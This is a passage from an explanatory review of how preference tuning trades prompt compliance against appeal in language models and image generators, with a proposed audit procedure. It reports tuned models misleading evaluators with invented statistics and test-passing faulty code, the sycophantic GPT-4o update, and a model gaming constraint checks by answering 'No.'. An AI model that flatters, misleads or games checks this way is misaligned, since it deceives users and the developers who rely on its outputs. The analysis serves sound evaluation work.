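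A reward model for text would have to pick out "follows the instructions" from thousands of learned features, using labels in which appeal and compliance often go together. LORI may then rank some other attribute first, such as length or confidence. It also requires an assumption about how many rewards there are, though in a simulation with ten, adding more than seven brought no improvement. Once a developer has two rewards in order, they still need a tuning method that respects the order. Hüyük and colleagues used a 1998 reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises rewards in turn up to a threshold, on a problem with two measurements per patient and a choice of whether to treat.

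## Checking what tuning did to a language model

Most developers tune on one score that mixes instruction following with appeal, rather than on several rewards in order of priority, so they have to find out afterwards what tuning did to each attribute. A score that gives instruction following little weight doesn't necessarily lower it, because the effect also depends on how the two attributes vary together in the model's answers.

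### When selection on a mixed reward lowers instruction following

Suppose a model writes many answers to one request. Let f be how well an answer follows the instructions and g how appealing it is. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. The reward is

r = 0.3f + 0.954g

so appeal counts for about three times as much as instruction following. The developer uses best-of-n selection with 16 answers.

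On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that lead carries over to f depends on the covariance of f with the reward, which is 0.3 + 0.954ρ. Selection therefore changes instruction following by an average of

1.77 × (0.3 + 0.954ρ) / √(1 + 0.572ρ)

where the square root is the standard deviation of the reward. The change in appeal follows in the same way, with 0.954 + 0.3ρ on top.

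| Correlation ρ | Change in instruction following | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.21 | +1.72 |
| 0 | +0.53 | +1.68 |
| −0.31 | 0 | +1.68 |
| −0.5 | −0.37 | +1.68 |

When the two attributes are uncorrelated, instruction following improves by about half a standard deviation despite its small weight, because the reward is still higher for the more compliant of two equally appealing answers. It gets worse only when the correlation ρ is below −0.3/0.954, or about −0.31. So a small weight reduces instruction following only if the attributes also conflict, and the weights determine how much conflict it takes.

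Appeal rises by almost the same amount in every row. A developer who measures only appeal would therefore see about the same gain whether instruction following had improved by half a standard deviation or fallen by a third of one. Selecting from more answers makes a loss worse. When ρ is −0.5, instruction following falls by 0.22 with four answers, 0.37 with 16 and 0.49 with 64.

The two notices are an extreme case of conflict, because the charming one lacks the date. But a notice with both the date and an appeal of 9 would score 18 under the same 3-to-1 weights, compared with B's 15. If a model sometimes writes notices like that, selection will favor them, and more users will get the date.

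In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this result that doesn't require normal distributions. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n selection changes the average of any attribute by n times the attribute's covariance with Uⁿ⁻¹. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the change depends on the attribute's covariance with exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty.

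When rewards are normally distributed, tuning changes instruction following in the same direction however hard the developer tunes. With other distributions, the direction can reverse. Under light tuning, it depends on the average rewards of compliant and non-compliant answers. Under heavy tuning, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. If those few break the instructions, a model can get better at following instructions at first and then get worse.

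### Early studies of constraints, correctness and judges

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned on human preference labels. Labellers judged that it followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because OpenAI had also fine-tuned InstructGPT on example answers, but the result fits the calculation. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text and often didn't attempt the task. Among its answers, those that follow the instructions are usually also the ones people like, so ρ is probably positive. Instruction following and appeal are more likely to conflict once nearly every answer attempts the task.

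*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning made a model's answers more often correct or only more convincing. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers for 250 questions per task, before and after tuning.

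| Reward used for tuning | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Model trained on judgements of this question task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passing the two easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The tuned models became better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics, and at writing faulty programs that passed the few tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues tuned models on a reward for true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

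Only the first row involves holistic preference labels, and all three rows concern accuracy. The models did as asked, either picking an answer and arguing for it or writing a program, so an audit that checked only instruction following would have found nothing wrong.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known right answers. They used it to test versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, each given supervised fine-tuning on one of three datasets, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). For comparison, they recorded scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether an answer is better than one from a fixed rival model.

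| Fine-tuning data | Instruction following | World knowledge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose every time, more than doubling in two cases, while instruction following hardly changed. These results are too imprecise to support Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that judges' preferences do not correlate with instruction following. The margin of error on each instruction-following score is about 3.5 points, larger than any of the changes, and the largest gain in judge score even coincided with the largest gain in instruction following. The clearest harm from tuning in this experiment was the fall in world knowledge, where the margin of error is only half a point.

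Another of their tests suggests what the judge was rewarding. The researchers altered the answers of their best-scoring model and had the judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 percent, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. The judge's ratings of style also correlated almost perfectly with its overall verdicts, but a halo effect could also explain this, because the same judge gave both at the same time.

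### User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

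On May 2, OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-up is a holistic verdict on a single answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the user ratings add two. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the reward by

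−(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1

Tuning discourages flattery when w is below one third and encourages it when w is above that. Each signal can look harmless by itself, but a modest change in the mix can reverse tuning's effect on flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model with and without the new ratings. User ratings are a likely cause, but the account doesn't show how much of the change they explain.

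OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model anyway are clearer. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, judged by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' verdict. The trial had the same weakness as the appeal column in the first table. If people rate flattering answers higher, a test based on their ratings will count flattery as an improvement.

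Shapira and colleagues studied when a reward has this effect. They took factual questions and added a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score.

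They then applied best-of-n selection to a model's own answers. As n grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favored agreement and less often where it favored correction. The same reward model and procedure therefore increased flattery on some questions and reduced it on others, as the average scores had predicted. The HUMAINE data showed that flattery has only a modest weight in people's votes overall, but flattering answers can still win on many requests.

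Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the message does the rating, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the messages. Hiring separate raters should weaken the effect, though a rater who doesn't share the user's mistake may still prefer an answer that would please the user.

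In this experiment, flattering the user meant getting a fact wrong. But when someone asks for an opinion on a poem, a model can flatter them without stating anything false. Neither flattery nor factual error has much to do with keeping to a word limit, which a flattering answer can still do.

### Constraint following before and after tuning

Explicit constraints are easier to check than flattery, because a program can count words or search for a forbidden one. The most common test is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with such constraints. On its strict measure, an answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. IFBench is newer and harder, with less familiar constraints.

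The largest drop appears in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models. NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and then tuned three smaller models on its scores. Two of these always reason before answering, and the third can also answer directly.

| Model | Arena-Hard | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
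| 8 billion parameters, always reasons | 71.7 → 89.9 | 66.3 → 45.5 | 23.2 → 23.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning optional | 70.0 → 90.1 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, always reasons | 76.9 → 93.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 | 24.3 → 25.6 |

A judge much preferred the tuned models, but their pass rate on simple constraints fell by 14 to 21 points. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went up, so the models had not become less capable in general. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the drop in pass rate mainly to an overlap in meaning between the tuning prompts and the prompts in IFEval. It adds that the reward model encourages qualities that people like but can conflict with strict constraints. The two causes may work together, since the overlap would help habits rewarded in tuning carry over to the test.

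IFBench scores, however, rose slightly. The models were already failing about three quarters of its prompts, so their scores had less room to fall, and its constraints may conflict less with the qualities the reward model scored highly. A breakdown by type of constraint would help decide between these explanations.

The loss was reversible. The next stage of training rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, and IFEval scores rose to between 81 and 90, well above where they had started. Arena-Hard scores fell by only 2 to 4 points. These models could therefore satisfy both the judge and the constraints, but the first reward had not required them to do both.

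NVIDIA's developers reversed the order for the next generation, training on constraints first and preferences later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) says that preference tuning now has a negligible effect on instruction-following scores, though it says elsewhere that preference tuning can partly trade off against instruction following. The preference tuning used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement instead of only producing a number. The earlier report had predicted that such a model would help, but the training data and the order of the stages changed too, so the new report doesn't show which change made the difference.

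Other developers have tuned on preferences without a loss in instruction following. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open model whose developers left preference tuning until last so that the model would have less time to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its Arena-Hard scores rose by 6 points on hard prompts and 14 on creative writing, and its IFBench score went from 80.0 to 80.7.

That result came after some failures. Instruction following got worse when the developers used prompts from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with varied and complex instructions, and when they used an unfiltered version of the prompts they finally chose. They left out all prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met them. In terms of the calculation, these were requests on which the reward was likely to favor the wrong answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* drew its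 tuning prompts from a collection that included HelpSteer3, so both reports of a loss may involve the same kind of prompt.

Two studies of DPO and similar methods also found no loss. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) repeated its training with four random seeds, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tuned a Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions.

| Source | Method | Test | Before | After |
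|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | DPO | IFEval | 52.7 | 54.9 |
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | SimPO, a variant of DPO | IFEval | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* | DPO | IFEval | 32.4 | 34.0 |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* | SimPO | IFEval | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| *Rufus-Air* | Reinforcement learning | IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |

These gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so at a pass rate near one half, each score has a standard error of about 2 points from prompt sampling alone. The studies are therefore better evidence that tuning did not cause a large loss than that it caused a real improvement.

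How heavily each developer tuned its model may explain much of the difference. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained for about 800 steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the released version of Rufus-Air comes from step 29. DPO may also change a model less than reinforcement learning does. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) built preference pairs in which the chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. DPO on these pairs gave an IFEval score of 76.9, while reinforcement learning from the same starting model, with the automatic constraint checks as the reward, gave 85.8. If DPO improves instruction following less when the labels are entirely about constraints, it probably also harms it less when the labels neglect them.

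Tuning can fail in the opposite direction as well. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model trained only on checkable constraints scored 89.4 on IFEval but got worse on Arena-Hard. The extreme case appears in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), where a model that could explain a subject at length replied with just "No." once the prompt included constraints. An answer that short will pass most word limits. Nor is a loss of constraint following peculiar to holistic labels. QUBRIC's own method scores answers against written criteria for each request, and it lowered IFEval by 1.7 points while raising Arena-Hard. (A later section covers training on checklists.)

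### An audit procedure

The calculation and the experiments suggest a way for a developer to check for this trade-off before any tuning. For each of several hundred requests with checkable constraints, the starting model generates 16 or more answers, a program marks which ones pass, and the reward model scores them all. If passing answers score lower on average than failing ones, even light tuning will probably lower compliance on that request. The developer should also look at the few highest-scoring answers, since those matter most under heavy tuning. This check takes far less compute than a training run and identifies the requests to watch.

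The test needs prompts on which compliance and appeal conflict. Ordinary prompts may show nothing, because a response can often be both appealing and compliant. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a good source of ideas. Its 1,012 prompts, in Chinese and English, ask models to go against their usual habits, for example by giving ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs, or by writing code without comments. A model can rank much lower on these prompts than on ordinary constraints. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked 5th of 15 on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval. The benchmark compares finished models, and the paper attributes such habits to supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show what preference tuning does. A developer would have to run the benchmark before and after preference tuning to measure that.

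*SciIF* (2026) also suggests which constraints cause trouble. It examined 48 IFEval prompts that a model failed at first and passed after training on automatic checks. Most involved limits on length, banned words or punctuation, or rules about capital letters. Before that training, the model tended to add introductions and helpful extras that broke these rules.

It is useful to pair each conflict prompt with a neutral one that makes the same request.

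| Request | Constraint likely to reduce appeal | Neutral constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about a grant | At most 50 words | Closing date in the first sentence |
| Ten pieces of fitness advice | No lists or paragraph breaks | Numbered from 1 to 10 |
| A database command | No comments or explanation | Code in a separate block |

To confirm that the constraints differ as intended, raters can compare compliant answers from each column without seeing the constraints. Suppose tuning then lowers the pass rate from 80 to 66 percent on conflict prompts and from 90 to 88 percent on neutral ones. About 2 points of the 14-point drop on conflict prompts probably come from a slight general decline in following constraints, and the other 12 from favoring appeal over compliance. If both pass rates fell by 14 points, a preference for appeal would be a poor explanation.

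Both versions of the model should answer the same prompts under the same settings, because this makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the pass rate on 500 prompts falls from 80 to 75 percent, with 10 percent of prompts going from pass to fail and 5 percent from fail to pass. The standard error of the change is then 1.7 points. With two separate sets of 500 prompts, it would be 2.6 points, and the same 5-point fall could be chance. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so several answers per prompt are better than one, and NVIDIA's developers averaged over eight.

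The developer should repeat the test at several points during tuning, not just at the end. If compliance declines gradually from the first step, that suggests the reward works against compliance on typical answers. If it rises and then falls, that suggests the model has started producing unusual answers that score very highly, and stopping earlier may be enough. *Rufus-Air* scored its model on outside prompts every five steps, but with the same reward model used for tuning. Those scores show whether the reward is still rising, but checking constraints requires a separate measure. If the developer uses the test results to decide when to stop, the final measurement needs a fresh set of prompts, because the chosen version will look better than it is on the prompts used to select it.

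Appeal needs to be measured separately, because an overall preference score such as Arena-Hard mixes it with everything else. One option is to show raters the answers with the constraint removed from the request. A rater who sees "write a notice about our grants", with no word limit, has no reason to mark down an 80-word notice for its length and can judge how appealing it is. Other raters can judge whether each answer contains what the user asked for, which would catch replies like "No." that pass every automatic check.

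To tell lost accuracy from increased flattery, the developer can ask questions with known answers twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer. If the model makes more mistakes on the neutral version than it did before tuning, it has lost knowledge or become careless with facts. If it makes more mistakes only when the user suggests them, it has become more flattering. To test for flattery where there is no correct answer, the developer can present the same mediocre poem as the user's own work and as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

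When an audit finds a loss of compliance, a second training run can help locate the cause. It should start from the same model and use the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but reward answers for passing the constraint checks. If compliance falls in the first run and rises in the second, the preference reward caused the loss. If it falls in both, the developer should look for a fault in the training setup before collecting new labels.

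## Checking what tuning did to an image generator

A developer can audit an image generator in much the same way, by giving the same prompts to the versions before and after tuning. Measuring the results is harder, because a program can count words but can't easily tell whether a picture looks gloomy. Researchers leave that judgment to people, reward models or other AI models, any of which may favor the more attractive picture.

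### The questions behind image labels

Many image reward models were trained on one of three collections of human labels. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instructions given to each collection's raters.

| Collection | Task | Wording | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Choose between two images | "Click the image you personally prefer." | PickScore |
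| HPD | Rank four images | Consider "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality" | HPSv2.1, HPSv3 |
| ImageRewardDB | Rank four images | "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness" | ImageReward |

Pick-a-Pic's raters decide for themselves what to base their choice on. HPD's raters have to combine appeal and prompt fidelity in one ranking, while the wording for ImageRewardDB doesn't mention appeal.

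In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) studied which attributes shape people's overall judgments of images. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from open models, using a five-point scale to judge overall quality and six attributes: aesthetics, style, stray artifacts, anatomy, composition, and whether the image contained the objects in the prompt. Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the prompted objects, and Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that this attribute may matter relatively little to people.

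That reading is too strong. "Composition" in this study meant the number and location of things in the prompt, which is also a matter of prompt fidelity, and it did go with higher overall ratings. One person also gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a halo effect could have made most of them follow the overall rating. It is easy to see whether a picture contains a tiger, and the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found in text ratings did not extend to such easy judgements, so the rating for objects may have been the most independent of the six specific ratings.

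Among multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated highly with the presence of the right objects, while GPT-4o's ratings of the six attributes correlated only weakly with one another. Yet GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. A developer who replaces human raters with a model could therefore get similar ratings for different reasons, and the difference might show only on unusual prompts.

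On ordinary prompts, the images people prefer are often the ones that follow the prompt more closely. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reports higher preference scores for images from generators that better distinguish a matching prompt from a mismatched one. It also shows pairs of high-quality images in which annotators chose the one that followed the prompt more closely. In one pair, for example, only the preferred image had its subject floating in the sky. These are selected examples, but they are some evidence that raters take the prompt into account.

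### Requests for unattractive pictures

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when fidelity and appeal conflict. To create 300 prompts, they had a language model rewrite captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions, so that each asked for effects people usually dislike, such as blur, bad lighting, clashing colors or warped shapes. They took the descriptions of these effects from the criteria for low marks in the labelling guidelines of VisionReward, a reward model that scores separate attributes. An artist might want such a picture for satire or to convey horror.

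A generator made one image from the original caption and another from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model then scored both images against the rewritten prompt, so the image with the requested flaws should have scored higher. Guo and colleagues had a multimodal language model judge which image fitted the prompt better, used its verdict as the correct answer, and left out ties.

| Model | Trained on preference labels? | Picked the image that fitted |
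|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance at picking the image that fit the prompt, which means it systematically favored the polished one. For a prompt that asked for poor lighting and heavy noise, it scored the polished image 11.56 and the fitting image 0.17.

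CLIP and BLIP are models trained to match images with text. Developers built many reward models by training one of the two further on preference labels. ImageReward started from BLIP and PickScore from CLIP. Guo and colleagues argue that the rewritten prompts can't be too hard to understand, since the models without preference training handled them well. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward models may have started from versions of CLIP and BLIP other than the ones tested. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, since GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model, agreed with only 85 percent of them. Neither problem is large enough to explain a score of 38 percent.

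PickScore's result shows that preference training doesn't have to do this much damage. Guo and colleagues suggest that HPSv3's bias may come partly from how its developers selected their labels. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80 percent of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 percent. People probably disagree most about deliberately ugly pictures, so this filter would tend to remove the pairs that could have taught the model when to accept one. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same model with and without the filter.

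It is also unclear whether HPSv3 mispredicted people's preferences. Its developers trained it to predict which image people like better, while Guo and colleagues tested whether it could identify the one that fits the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a blurred, badly lit photo of a cat. If most raters would choose a sharp photo anyway, HPSv3 has predicted their labels correctly, and the raters put appeal before the request. If most would choose the blurred one, HPSv3 has learned from ordinary prompts to score polished images higher, and has wrongly done the same for an unusual prompt. More labels on prompts like this one would fix the second problem but not the first. Guo and colleagues seem to lean towards the first explanation, since they describe the behaviour as a result of the models' objectives rather than a technical failure.

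### Tuned generators and their bases

Guo and colleagues gave the same prompts to ten generators, including several tuned models and their baselines. A generator succeeded on a prompt if the judge rated its new image a better fit to the rewritten prompt than its image from the original caption. This is a lenient test, because even a slight move towards the requested effects counts. Guo and colleagues also report a measure of fit from BLIP.

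| Generator | Success rate | BLIP measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux, heavily tuned for appeal | 36.3% | 0.813 |
| PrefFlux, preference-tuned | 59.7% | 0.917 |
| Flux Krea, preference-tuned | 78.3% | 0.950 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 0.915 |
| Playground, tuned for appeal | 58.0% | 0.912 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 0.938 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 68.7% | 0.942 |
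| The same, tuned on prompt fidelity | 72.3% | 0.958 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 0.957 |

DanceFlux succeeded on about 59 fewer prompts than Flux Dev, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Playground also did significantly worse than SDXL. The model tuned on PickScore succeeded on only six fewer prompts than its base (p = 0.57), so there is no good evidence that tuning reduced its success rate. Its images became more polished, with an average HPSv3 score of 10.7 against 6.5 for the base. Tuning seems to have made them more conventionally attractive while still moving them in the requested direction about as often.

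The results depend on the choice of judge. On the BLIP measure, Playground and SDXL score nearly the same, the PickScore-tuned model scores slightly above its base, and only DanceFlux scores clearly below the model it came from. So the evidence for a loss is strong for DanceFlux and much weaker for the others.

PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and Flux Krea did best in the family. Flux Krea started from an earlier version of the model without preference tuning, and Guo and colleagues suggest that its own tuning was lighter or aimed at a narrower taste. It is therefore a poor comparison with Flux Dev, but its results show that a preference-tuned generator can still follow such prompts.

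In another experiment, they tried to rule out the possibility that DanceFlux just couldn't start an image with the requested flaws. They gave it images in which Nano Banana, a Google model, had already produced those flaws, and had it redraw them halfway using the same prompt. DanceFlux cleaned up the images, raising their HPSv3 scores by an average of 3.13 points. Flux Krea raised them by 2.18, so part of DanceFlux's increase may come from redrawing by any model of this kind.

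### Negative emotions and real art

The rewritten prompts changed several things at once, so Guo and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They used Nano Banana to generate a happy face and then edit it to look angry, afraid or sad, aiming to keep everything else the same. Reward models then scored both images against a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Share of correct choices | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
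|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt was for an angry face, HPSv3 selected the happy one 81 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a conflict than the blurred photographs, because an angry face can be drawn just as well as a happy one. It is also easy to see at a glance whether a face is angry.

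The generators partly matched this pattern. On a BLIP measure of how well each model produced an emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness, while Flux Dev scored around 0.5 for all three. DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev for happiness, 0.61 to 0.50. PrefFlux was within 0.02 of Flux Dev for anger and sadness and scored higher for fear.

Prompts for social criticism gave a similar result, though it is harder to measure. Given a prompt for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war, DanceFlux produced a clean, somewhat warm image. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher than Flux Krea's in all 20 such pairs. They chose not to score how critical each picture was and published the images for readers to judge.

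They also scored famous paintings against plain factual captions. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23. Nano Banana's images for ordinary captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the painting scored about 2.3 standard deviations below that average. Roughly 10,000 real artworks also scored lower than AI images, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

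These reward models were trained mainly on AI-generated images, so a painting may score badly just because it differs from their training data. Guo and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that modern generators can imitate such styles, that failing to recognise important art is itself a bias, and that tuning will discourage any style with a low reward, whatever the reason. The last point is the most convincing, but it holds only if an AI imitation of *The Scream* scores as low as a photograph of the original.

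Guo and colleagues also answer the broader objection that most users want attractive pictures. They accept that a generator may follow the general taste by default, but they think an explicit request should override it, because otherwise users have to adapt their wishes to the model. To the objection that allowing for ugly pictures would make ordinary ones worse, they reply that Nano Banana and GPT-Image already do well at both. This shows that one model can do both, but not that a small open model could learn to without making its ordinary pictures worse.

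Developers can also steer an existing generator away from polished images by telling it what to avoid. Guo and colleagues found that this "negative guidance" sometimes produced better results than Nano Banana, but only when it was carefully adjusted for each case.

All of these figures come from prompts chosen to create a conflict between following instructions and making an appealing picture. DanceFlux's 36 percent success rate on requests for blur and distortion is not an estimate of its success rate on ordinary prompts, and someone who asks for three dogs on a sunny beach may never notice the bias. To estimate how many users the problem affects, a developer would also need to know how often people want unattractive pictures, which the 300 prompts don't measure.

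### Why raters' taste in faces matters

Mannering and colleagues studied the people who supply the labels. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets, believing that AI had generated all of them, although half were real photographs of celebrities. Some people ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards everyone rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked.

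The analysis compared the two real photographs in each set, neither of which should have been a much better "generation" than the other. People still tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006). They showed a weaker tendency to favor trustworthy-looking faces and no tendency to favor familiar ones.

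The bias was larger with the aesthetic wording than with the fidelity wording (p = 0.028). This supports the idea that label designers can shift attention away from appeal by changing the question, but the evidence is fairly weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided p-value would be about 0.056. The fidelity wording also only reduced the bias, just as warnings and instructions did not remove the biases described earlier. People who took longer over the survey showed less bias too, but this result was not statistically significant.

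The order of the questions might also explain the result. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Asking a separate group to rate the faces would have avoided this.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard of the kind that ranks generators by users' votes. Such leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry model. They entered real photographs and AI images as the two competitors and chose which faces represented each.

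| Faces chosen | Attractiveness, real | Attractiveness, AI | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive AI | 34.1 | 67.9 | AI by 124 |
| More attractive real, less attractive AI | 63.5 | 53.7 | Real by 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67 percent of the time, and a lead of 12 means winning about 52 percent. The attractive AI faces beat photographs of real people, though Mannering and colleagues assume the photographs are at least as realistic. The lead in the second row is much smaller, partly because the difference in attractiveness is 10 points instead of 34. That lead disappears with the fidelity wording alone.

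The simulation shows that a generator could climb a leaderboard by making the people in its images better looking, but not that any generator has done so. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as a constructed scenario. Real leaderboards also include prompts for landscapes, posters and animals, where facial attractiveness doesn't matter.

### How the bias reaches reward models and pictures

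To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 faces and used an image-editing model to change 40 attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images. They had the reward models score each image against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how strongly the score rose with the size of the edit. For four of the five preference-trained models, the "attractive" edit had the strongest correlation of all 40. The table shows these correlations beside the results from Guo and colleagues' 300 prompts.

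| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Picked the image that fitted a conflict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2% |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for CLIP, or for an aesthetics predictor that was not trained on these preference labels, so the pattern likely comes from preference training.

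ImageReward had the weakest bias, and it vanished when a language model wrote a detailed caption for each face. Mannering and colleagues think this may be because ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity and not personal taste. But those raters also described the images in writing and scored their quality before ranking them, which may have made them look more carefully. The wording of the instructions also can't explain every result in the table. PickScore's labels came from the most personal question, yet it was the best of the preference-trained models at recognising requests for unattractive pictures. A reward model can strongly favour attractive faces when the prompt doesn't mention looks, and still respond when a prompt clearly asks for something else.

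The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, for instance by adding makeup or smoothing the image. But HPSv3, the only one of these models trained partly on real images, also scored real photographs higher when people had labelled the faces attractive. The correlation was 0.35 in each of two datasets, which is weaker than in the edited images, but editing can't explain it.

Next, Mannering and colleagues used reward models to tune two image generators. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. After three rounds, both generators produced more attractive faces, as rated from 0 to 1 by a separate model trained on human ratings. The faces also became younger and more often female.

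Unlike the two tuning experiments, another test used an instruction that conflicts with appeal, "a photo of an unattractive face". It applied ReNO, which raises the reward by adjusting the random noise from which a picture starts and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Before the adjustment, PixArt-α followed the prompt well, with an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average was 0.87. SDXL-Turbo followed the prompt less well to begin with, and its average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

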